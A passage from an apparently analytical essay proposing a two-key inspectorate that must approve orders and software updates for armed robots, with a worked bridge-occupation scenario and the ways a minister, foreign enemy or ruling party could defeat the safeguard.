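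The inspectorate has no weapons and can't order an operation. It receives a copy of every order to armed machines and reports to a committee that includes the opposition. It also holds a second key for software updates and for any order that sends armed machines into or around the capital. If the government and the inspectorate disagree, a judge on call decides.

Suppose the defence minister orders 500 armed robots to occupy the road bridge at two in the morning. They stay in their depot while the duty inspector asks why he needs them. The minister claims that enemy raiders are coming. The inspector finds no sign of a raid and refuses, and the judge agrees with him. China's emergency exception would have let the minister act first and face a review the next morning. This design has no such exception for machines, but human troops can still move without a second approval. In a real raid, those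 troops might have to hold the bridge alone for an hour while the inspector checks the order.

The minister could also arrest the inspector or order engineers to remove the lock. Spare keys in several places and an automatic alarm would only delay him and give police, soldiers and the public time to react. If human troops had almost disappeared, there might be nobody left to react, so a country that adopted this design should keep some soldiers near the capital. A foreign enemy could also attack the key system and stop the robots from moving when the country needed them.

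The design would fail if one party controlled both the courts and two-thirds of the legislature, because that party could elect a friendly inspector and rely on friendly judges. The inspectorate would then be no more independent than the officers who supervised Cuba's army for the ruling party in 1965.
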